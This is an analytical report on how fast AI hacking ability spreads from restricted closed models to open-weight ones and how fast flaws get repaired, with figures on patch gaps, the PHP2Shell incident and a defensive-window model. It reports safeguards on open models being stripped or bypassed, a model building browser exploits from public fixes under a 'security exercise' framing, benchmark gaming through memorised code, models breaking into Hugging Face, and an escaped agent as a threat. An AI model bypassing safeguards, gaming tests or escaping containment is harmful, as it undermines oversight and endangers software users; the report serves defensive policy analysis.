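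The tie on CyberGym does little to show which model is stronger, because Epoch considered the test essentially saturated, meaning that the best models could hardly score any higher. On ExploitBench, which leaves more room for improvement, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, far behind Mythos 5's 78%. Four months after Anthropic's announcement, a company that publishes its models' weights had come close in finding flaws but not in exploiting them.

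The defensive window ends when any developer releases a comparable model without lasting controls. A rival that builds such a model doesn't end the window if it restricts the model too, as OpenAI did. But as more companies reach that level, it becomes more likely that one of them will release a model without those controls, and the leading laboratories can't prevent this by being careful with their own.

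### Repairs that reveal the flaw

Finding and repairing thousands of flaws in a few months could also help attackers, because each published repair shows them where to look. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program and see what its programmers changed. Users remain exposed during the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and reaching their machines.

Developers try to limit this risk by keeping the details secret. The usual convention is to disclose a flaw 90 days after its discovery or, if a repair comes sooner, about 45 days after the repair. For many of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found by April, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the flaw now. But developers can't hide the repair to an open-source program, because its code is public.

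Restricted release is more useful here than for finding flaws. An attacker who learns of a flaw from its repair still has to build a working attack, the skill in which Epoch found the clearest jump. Keeping Mythos Preview from attackers should therefore have made the patch gap less dangerous while its partners were publishing their repairs. Without the search, the flaws would have remained for attackers to find with later models. The benefit of restricting release shrinks as models that anyone can download get better at exploitation, so defenders have good reason to install the repairs promptly.

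### A wait before the next model

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed another way to add time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines legislation that would require a leading laboratory to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Project Glasswing delayed the spread of a model that already existed, whereas this wait would delay the arrival of its successor. Defenders would have longer to work with the current model before anyone had a better one, and the laboratory could study a new system before relying on it for research. Studying it first could reduce dangers inside the laboratory, which restricting release does not address. But the wait would not slow a competitor outside the law's reach that was still trying to match the current model. If such competitors kept working while the leaders paused,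 each pause would shorten the leaders' advantage, leaving less time in which they could give defenders a model that nobody else had.

The proposed wait is also about as long as the nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. Well before those weeks ended, Anthropic was finding flaws in open-source software faster than the maintainers could fix them.

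## How fast open weights spread the capability

Anthropic could obey the US government's order to shut off Fable 5 in June because every copy of the model ran on computers Anthropic controlled. Four days after the order, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. Nobody could have shut that model off in the same way, because anyone could already have downloaded the weights and shared copies. The diffusion lag for an ability therefore ends permanently when someone publishes the weights of a model that has it.

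### What a developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, block dangerous requests with classifiers, ban users, and repair a safeguard after someone bypasses it. These measures work only because users have to go through the developer's servers. Anthropic caught the spies in 2025 because it could see how they used its model. If they had run an open model on their own machines, no AI company would have had a record of what they did.

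Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, so the refusals remain after the weights are published. But AISI notes that people who have the weights can often undo this training easily. In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute it. If Z.ai later published a safer version, it couldn't make anyone switch to it.

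### Measuring a lag

To measure a lag, researchers test an open model, find the earliest closed model that did equally well, and count the months between the two releases. AISI, for example, gave several models 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged from ones suited to somebody with a technical background but little knowledge of security to ones suited to specialists with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so the lag on these tasks was four months.

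The measured lag also depends on when the count ends. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares open and closed models on a general index of AI ability. On November 4, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 no open model had beaten it, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

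Ability at exactly Kimi K3.1 Pro's level was available only in closed models for 64 days. Ability slightly beyond that level had existed in closed models for up to 93 days by December 3, and nobody could yet download a model that had it. The lag measured on an open model's release day is therefore the shortest wait, and abilities that fall between one open release and the next take longer to spread.

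These counts start from a closed model's release. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the full diffusion lag longer than the measured one. However, defenders' time to prepare usually starts when they get access to a model, because they can't prepare with one they don't have.

A four-month lag leaves a model further behind when the leading models are improving faster. *The state of open source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which favours open source, fits METR's data on task length and finds that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. By that estimate, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. AISI estimated in February that the length of security task closed models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means closed models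 can handle security tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can. The danger from open models can still grow if the lag stays steady, because they would be improving as fast as closed ones.

### Why the estimates differ

In July, AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months overall, with the longer figure coming from longer tasks. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack long enough for small errors to add up, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. But AISI has few simulations of this kind and treats this comparison as weaker evidence. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

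It isn't clear whether hacking ability spreads more slowly than other abilities. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of hacking tests and found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models. For general ability, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months since January. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the reverse for the earlier model, which was about four months behind at hacking and six months behind overall. Both could be right about the models they tested. Z.ai may have put more effort into programming and security than into other subjects.

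Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. A developer can train for a public test, deliberately or not. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes an experiment in which the security research firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so memorisation doesn't necessarily distort the lag, but it does make scores a poor guide to how well any model would find flaws in unfamiliar software.

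Historical comparisons are even less reliable. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the gap was narrowest around January 2025, when DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released its model R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which matches models on a single index, finds the widest gap, nearly ten months, for a DeepSeek model released one month before R1.

| Source | Published | What it compares | Lag |
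|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall ability, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
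| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | about 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |

Persuading the few Chinese companies that develop the leading open models to stop publishing weights would probably lengthen the lag by only a few months. Amazon published its open model Ergo on December 1, and by Raschka's method it was 175 days behind the best closed models.

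### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August 2026, a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On September 29, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's were now available to attackers.

Their main evidence comes from two tests of exploitation. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how powerful an attack the model can build from it. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. The other test has 100 tasks based on open-source projects, and in each one the model has to take full control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4%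 of them and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never succeeded, and Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

Both models failed most of the time on these tests, so neither would count as dependable. But someone running an open model privately can keep trying without a provider noticing the failures.

In simulated tests, Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple methods. The same methods never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

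Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells access to closed models, and a cheap open model that performs nearly as well competes directly with them. A report that such models are dangerous also supports rules that would burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. The safeguards comparison deserves particular caution, because Anthropic chose the methods and tested its own products alongside a rival's.

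Other results mostly support the exploitation scores. ExploitBench also gives partial credit for each stage of an attack, and Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on that measure. CAISI, a government body that doesn't sell models, had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Scores from different testers aren't strictly comparable, and CAISI scored GLM-5.2 three points lower than Z.ai did. These results put GLM-5.3 roughly level with April's Mythos Preview, but still well behind Mythos 5.

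Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI, in an assessment published on September 17, found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to the newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

Independent tests also show that recent open models do little to prevent their use in cyberattacks. Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model refused none. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 usually refused questions that stated a malicious purpose but never refused to build an attack when no such purpose was stated. Hackers rarely need to tell a model their motives, so these refusals would protect few people.

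GLM-5.3 was further behind on whole operations, completing three of Irregular's thirteen scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model still trailed the leaders. Pogorelec writes that Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

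Epoch's estimate of six to seven months could fit either result. Counting back from when Epoch published in October gives March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February, when Opus 4.6 was among the best models. Epoch's estimate also combines many kinds of test, and a model can catch up quickly in one skill and slowly in others.

Moonshot's models caught up in a different order. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, released in July, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it only three months earlier. But on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. The best closed models did so for an average of 20.

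Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally well on three new ranges with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Neither completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights almost five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to approved defenders. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July, while the models anyone could download had become more capable.

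### Other ways for a capability to spread

A developer can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method known as distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai might have distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios. If distillation is important, restricting a closed model also slows the open models that would have learned from it. Distillation is a less obvious explanation for GLM-5.3's skill at exploitation, because Fable 5 had safeguards on hacking and few outsiders could use Mythos Preview.

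Thieves who copied a laboratory's weights would have its best model the same day and could publish it or keep it to themselves. Attackers can also get a current model through illegally resold access, which the NCSC found them using in autumn 2026, but the developer can still monitor the account and close it.

### What defenders get from open models

Open models can help defenders for the same reasons they help attackers. A bank can search its own code without sending it to an AI company, and no company or government can take the model away during an emergency. Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2 this way after its breach in July.

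SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai used the model defensively to find 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including operating systems and browser engines. Z.ai rated 1,097 of the flaws as medium to high severity, and some were about 40 years old. The company also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) suggests that the model could make such searches cheaper for companies.

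Publishing weights cannot give these defenders a head start, however, because attackers can download the model on the same day. The effect on the defensive window depends on the defender. Anthropic's partners had a few months with Mythos Preview before anyone could download an open model that exploited flaws about as well. Most organisations never had access to a Mythos model without safeguards, so they had no window at this level of capability. An open model still helps them, since they would otherwise have weaker tools against attackers, but they must prepare while attackers have the same model.

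### Money, skill and the missing attacks

The weights are free to download, but running the model costs money. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so even at one byte each they take up 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary gaming card has. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips, and most attackers would have to rent such chips too.

AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6. At $46 per attempt, attacking 10,000 networks once each would cost $460,000. This could deter a small gang from attacking at random, but not a government or anyone with a few valuable targets. The same attempt costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though that model is much less likely to get far. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on Firefox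 for roughly $1,000 each.

Costs also fall quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards trail the best models by a year or less. If that pattern holds for hacking, someone with a good home computer could have Mythos Preview's abilities by about spring 2027.

Attackers also need skill. In June, Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that many of the AI-made attack tools researchers had found in use weren't very good, and that criminals' skill at using AI lagged behind their ambitions. According to the hosting company Donweb's article *GLM-5.3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote on October 6, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert took this as a reason not to ban open models.

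That is some evidence against the more alarming predictions, but it is weaker than it looks, because investigators struggle to identify the model behind an attack when no provider has records of its use, and a month is a short time to plan, carry out and discover a serious intrusion. By the end of October, after a run of critical flaws in widely used software, Lambert was reconsidering the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). The following month, the NCSC found attackers running agents on cheap open models, though mostly against familiar weaknesses.

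### Leaving attack material out of training

A developer who intends to publish a model can try to limit its hacking ability by filtering its training data. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, an October article in The Next Web, reports that this lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous model's 33%.

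The filtered model fails the test twice as often as it would without the filtering, which could matter in a long attack where every step has to work. But the filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, probably because much of hacking is understanding and writing code, and Moonshot could hardly remove those skills without ruining the model for its customers.

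Knowledge filtered out of a model stays missing when somebody copies the weights, whereas a classifier does not carry over with them. A user can try to restore the knowledge by training the model on attack material, and Moonshot cannot prevent this. Many attacks may not require this retraining, since AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro after the filtering and still found it comparable to Mythos 5.

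## How long it takes to turn a found flaw into protection

Attackers who download a capable model still need flaws that nobody has repaired. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than repairing them, partly because months can pass before anyone reads a report or installs a finished repair.

### One flaw from report to installation

Suppose an AI model finds the missing size check in the photo viewer described earlier, which volunteers maintain. Somebody should first confirm that the flaw is real, which is called triage, because false reports waste the volunteers' time. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that in six months reviewers checked only about 6,000 of the possible flaws that Claude models had found in open-source software. As of November 2, outside security firms had examined 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws (Anthropic,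 2026). At 1,000 a month, the firms would need more than two and a half years to examine the rest.

Maintainers normally have 90 days after receiving a report before Anthropic publishes the details. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, notes that Anthropic can allow 14 more days if a repair is under way. Patching is often quicker. Anthropic's average for a serious flaw was two weeks, though this can include only finished patches.

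Next, the maintainers test the repair. Zhang and colleagues, who studied DARPA's contest, spent two weeks of one person's time reviewing about 110 AI-written patches, or less than an hour each. The finished repair then waits for the next release. Firefox and Chrome release new versions weekly, while Microsoft publishes most of its fixes monthly.

Installing the patch is the longest of the stages that have been measured well. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days to patch other flaws. Moody's, the credit-rating company, based these figures on data from February 2026, so they mostly describe the period before AI multiplied the number of patches.

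### Browsers, company servers and hospital equipment

These medians don't show the large differences between kinds of machine. A browser downloads its own updates, and the user only has to restart it. The maker tests one program for everybody, so most users can have a repair within days of its release.

A company's server usually runs programs that the maker of the updated software has never seen. Before installing the update, staff have to check that it doesn't break those programs and find a time to take the server offline. They can do this faster when ordered to. In 2021 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, began a catalogue of flaws that attackers were exploiting and generally gave federal agencies two weeks to repair each newly discovered one.

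Industrial equipment takes even longer to patch, because stopping a power station to update a controller may be more disruptive than most attacks. The security standard for the North American power grid, CIP-007, gives operators 35 days to assess a new patch and another 35 to either install it or write a plan for reducing the risk.

A hospital often can't repair a scanner itself and has to wait for the manufacturer. In guidance from 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration asked manufacturers to test and distribute repairs for unacceptable security risks within 60 days of learning about them. The hospital's own work starts after that. In 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the Windows flaw that the attack used.

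Attackers are often faster than any of these schedules except the browser's. The security company Rapid7 found that most exploitation begins soon after a flaw becomes public (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). But Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, measured a median of 272 days between a flaw's publication and its confirmed exploitation across 1,656 entries in CISA's catalogue. Only about 23% of those flaws were in the catalogue within a week of publication.

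Heaton's median probably overstates how long attackers take to start using a flaw, because CISA added many old flaws when it started the catalogue, and a flaw can enter the catalogue well after the first attack. The long delays still suggest that not everyone installs repairs promptly, since attackers would have little use for year-old flaws if everyone did.

Companies can reduce the danger by choosing what to fix first. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact subset of flaws, so a backlog of 1,000 unrepaired flaws may contain only a few that matter. But attackers have ignored many of the others because they were hard to exploit, and AI is making exploitation easier.

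### More reports than repairs

Large companies now release far more fixes than they used to. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security. Anthropic had reported in May that the latest release from the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Windows updates combine many fixes, so customers don't have to install 1,400 separate repairs, but each large update gives them more to test.

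Open-source projects have not kept up as well. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines the public ledger in which Anthropic records the flaws its models find. On November 2 the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, only 15 more than in September. Another 4,866 were with maintainers but not marked as fixed.

Anthropic's own dashboard gives a better picture. It listed 629 flaws as patched by the same date. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the dashboard counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, and that only 217 of these are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). By that count, maintainers patched 208 flaws in about two months,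 so repair had not stalled, contrary to what VulnCheck's figure suggests. More than half of the 4,866 outstanding reports had arrived since September, and many were still within the 90-day limit.

Even so, reports have grown much faster than repairs. The table compares the dashboard's November figures with its May figures, which Openwall (2026) preserved in a mailing-list post.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
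|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number without one tripled. Patched flaws may still endanger users, because the dashboard counts a flaw as patched once a fix is available, even if they haven't installed it.

Maintainers complain about the quality of the reports as well as the number. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The curl project stopped handling minor and moderate flaws in private after what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. People now have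 to report these flaws on a public page, where attackers can read them too.

Anthropic has moved some of the checking to the maintainers. In October it launched a scanner that projects can request, and it sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything at once. This avoids the queue at the outside firms, but the maintainers still have to read the reports. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) acknowledges that many reported findings duplicated others that its models had found. Claude also tends to exaggerate the danger, which makes it hard for volunteers to tell which reports are urgent. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of one set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

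Sending fewer, better reports seems to help. KIberblick runs its own small search and checks every finding before a maintainer sees it. It reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. But the projects may have been unusually responsive, and the checking is human work that Anthropic can't find enough people to do.

### The race that a repair starts

Until recently, few attackers had the skill to turn a public repair into a working attack before users received the update.

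Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26. For each version, they gave the model only what an outsider could have known on the day of release, including fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet shipped. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

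GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked the work, which the researchers had described to the model as a security exercise.

The price per attack excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including early trials and a realistic offline test environment. They spent about as much on Chrome without success, though they warn that a stronger open model or better instructions might have worked.

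The six successes are also less independent than they look, because attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Mozilla repaired that flaw on October 27, after the researchers reported it, which should make future attacks of this kind harder. But an attacker who found such a flaw would have kept it secret and could have used it with one newly published fix after another.

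Weekly releases still leave users exposed. If Mozilla publishes a fix just after one release and ships it in the next, users wait about seven days, so an attacker who needs two days to turn the fix into an attack has five days to use it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to the main release sooner. Keeping source code secret gives less protection than it used to, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what changed in a Windows update without it.

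It has also become harder to rely on secrecy before a patch is released. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the open-source maintainer Anil Madhavapeddy, whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of what it concerned. He could have exploited it well before the patch was public. Maintainers usually warn large users about a serious flaw in advance so that they can prepare, and each warning could now give an attacker a starting point.

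### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that in 2024 researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Nobody fixed them because nobody could see a way to exploit them. Earlier in 2026 the security company Calif, with help from AI, built working attacks from two flaws that had been in PHP for more than a decade. Together the two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in.

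Calif reported what it had found to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The foundation then spent months quietly getting fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release on October 21. It receives more and more bug reports, but has little money and about as many contributors as before.

The flaws did not stay completely secret. Amazon later found that someone had tried the attack on one of its decoy servers on October 17, four days before the release. The attacker may have stolen the details or found the flaws independently. By the morning of October 21, people were spreading rumours online that working attacks had leaked. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects some of these rumours.

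The foundation published the fixes at 14:00 UTC that day. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed. Others switched their sites off until they could update. *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026) counts 32 British government services that went offline, mostly as a precaution. Some Japanese banks did the same.

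*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that large-scale attempts began shortly after the release. By the next day, Cloudflare had counted millions. But German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Later that month, attackers broke into some researchers' decoys, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no sign of mass exploitation.

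On October 28, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries in targeted attacks and reached a network connected to the US government. Firewalls are easy to overlook in such an emergency because their owners may not know that the firewalls contain PHP.

By December people were asking whether the reaction had been excessive, a question Irei (2026) discusses in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. It is hard to say how much the precautions contributed to the quiet outcome, because early repairs at large hosts protected many sites and the flaws were difficult to exploit. Whittaker credits the preparation but also thinks everyone was lucky.

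Many websites also remained exposed. The foundation issued fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5, but many servers run older ones, and upgrading an old site can mean rewriting parts of it. The decision in 2024 is perhaps more worrying. Maintainers with limited time reasonably leave a bug alone if nobody can exploit it, but that reasoning no longer holds when attackers get better tools. Other projects have presumably made the same decision about many old bugs, and would have to recheck them with each new generation of models.

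### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification can avoid this cycle of discovery and repair. Engineers write a precise specification of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code meets it for every possible input, whereas testing can try only some. The best-known example is the seL4 kernel, which Drexler cites as evidence that software can resist even a superintelligent hacker.

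*seL4* (2009), by Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, described the first complete proof. The proof rules out whole classes of flaw, including the kind in the photo viewer. Later proofs showed that seL4 keeps programs apart unless somebody has given them permission to interact. In a DARPA project, professional hackers started with control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer, and seL4 kept them from reaching the rest.

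The original proof of seL4 holds only if the processor, the compiler and a small amount of start-up code work correctly, though later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The guarantee doesn't cover secrets that leak through how long an operation takes. It also doesn't make the programs running on seL4 correct, so a hospital's records program could still show a patient's file to the wrong doctor.

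The proof also took far more work than the code. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C, which took around two person-years to design and write. The proof took about 20 person-years, nearly half of it spent on tools and methods that others could reuse. It is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of code. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines. At seL4's rate, proving it correct would take about 69,000 person-years, and probably more, because nobody designed Linux with a proof in mind.

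AI has made the proofs themselves much faster to write. *VeruSAGE* (2025) tested models on 849 proof tasks from eight real systems of verified software written in Rust. The best combination of model and scaffold completed more than 80% of them, and more than 90% of a further set that human experts had not yet finished.

In the *VeruSAGE* tasks, however, people had already written the specifications and designed the code to be verifiable. Most existing software has no exact specification, and a proof based on a wrong specification guarantees the wrong behaviour. AI can draft specifications too, but someone who knows how the hospital works still has to decide which doctors may see which records.

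Verified software also has to replace what people already use. That takes longer than installing a patch, because owners must move their data and adapt or replace everything that depended on the old program. Small components that many systems share, such as the code that opens image files, are therefore the most promising place to start. Their correct behaviour is fairly easy to specify, and the makers of browsers and phones can deliver them through automatic updates. A factory controller whose owner updates it every few years would get the same protection much later.

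## How long the head start would need to be

For software, researchers have measured most of the intervals that determine whether defenders can finish in time. These measurements give a rough idea of how much of a head start defenders have and how much they need.

### The first actor to arrive

The clock starts when defenders first get a capable security service. Every actor outside the defence effort then faces up to three delays. The diffusion lag *D* is the wait for an equal capability, the conversion lag *C* is the time needed to turn that capability into an agent, and *R* is any further delay that the actor accepts by choice or under a law. The defensive window *W* is the smallest total for any actor:

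*W* = min (*D* + *C* + *R*)

If a defence takes time *B* to build, the services-first premise holds for it when *W* is at least as long as *B*.

The table applies this to four kinds of actor, using the measurements from earlier sections.

| Actor | Diffusion lag | Conversion lag | Delay by choice or law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone using an open-weight model | 4 to 7 months | up to half a month | none |
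| A rival laboratory | weeks | almost none | as long as it restricts its model |
| A thief who copies the weights | none after the theft | up to half a month | none |
| An agent that escapes from the leading laboratory's tests | none | almost none | as long as containment holds |

AISI describes the four to seven months by which open models lag as defenders' time to prepare. That is a fair estimate of *W* only if none of the other actors reaches the same capability sooner. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month, so nearly all of the delay had to come from a rival's restraint. A developer that takes part in the defence effort isn't necessarily safe either. OpenAI was already helping open-source projects find flaws when models in its own tests broke into Hugging Face.

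Because *W* is a minimum, it can be short even if the average delay is long. Suppose five laboratories could each release a comparable model without controls, and each has a 10% chance of doing so within five months. If their decisions are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. A law lengthens the window only if it binds whoever would otherwise arrive first. Holding back every American laboratory for three months would add nothing if the first actor were using a model whose weights a Chinese company had published.

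The sum can also overstate the window. An attacker can write the scaffold while waiting for the model, so the conversion lag may overlap entirely with the diffusion lag. Toner warns that somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The window would then close without anyone releasing a new model.

### A worked example

Suppose open models arrive after five months and turning one into an agent takes another half a month, which gives a window of 5.5 months. Suppose also that defenders know about every flaw on the first day and fix half of the remaining flaws every three months. Three months is close to the median of 87 days that Moody's found organisations took to patch flaws already under attack.

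If *h* is the time needed to fix half of the remaining flaws, the share still open when the window closes is:

Share open = 2^(−*W*/*h*)

If *W* is 5.5 months and *h* is three months, about 28% of the flaws are still open when the window ends. Reducing that share to 1% takes about 20 months, more than three and a half times the length of the window. The next table varies the assumptions one at a time.

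| Assumption | Window | Time to fix half | Still open at the end | Time to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 5.5 months | 3 months | 28% | 20 months |
| No conversion lag | 5 months | 3 months | 31% | 20 months |
| Diffusion lag of 7 months | 7.5 months | 3 months | 18% | 20 months |
| Diffusion lag of 10 months | 10.5 months | 3 months | 9% | 20 months |
| Repairs twice as fast | 5.5 months | 1.5 months | 8% | 10 months |
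| Repairs three times as fast | 5.5 months | 1 month | 2% | 7 months |
| Repairs half as fast | 5.5 months | 6 months | 53% | 40 months |

Turning services into an agent now takes days or weeks, and the exact figure changes the result by only a few percentage points. Dai and Shah spent much of their 2019 exchange on how hard this conversion would be. The delay would matter a great deal if agents still needed a breakthrough that took ten years.

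Doubling the window has the same effect on the share of flaws left open as doubling the speed of repair, because that share depends only on the ratio of the window to the repair time. In practice the speed of repair matters more, since it varies far more. Measured diffusion lags for hacking range from about four to ten months, while repairs can take days for a browser and years for a factory controller. To leave only 1% of flaws open after 5.5 months, defenders would need to fix half of the remaining flaws every 25 days. Without faster repairs, they would need a diffusion lag of more than 19 months, about twice the longest measured.

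The example also favors defenders. It treats repair as a single step, although maintainers first have to write the patch and users then have to install it. If half of the cases complete each step within three months, 64% of the flaws are still open after 5.5 months, and it takes about 29 months for that share to fall to 1%. Defenders also don't know every flaw on the first day. If their search misses a fifth of them, the share left open in the basic example rises from 28% to 42%.

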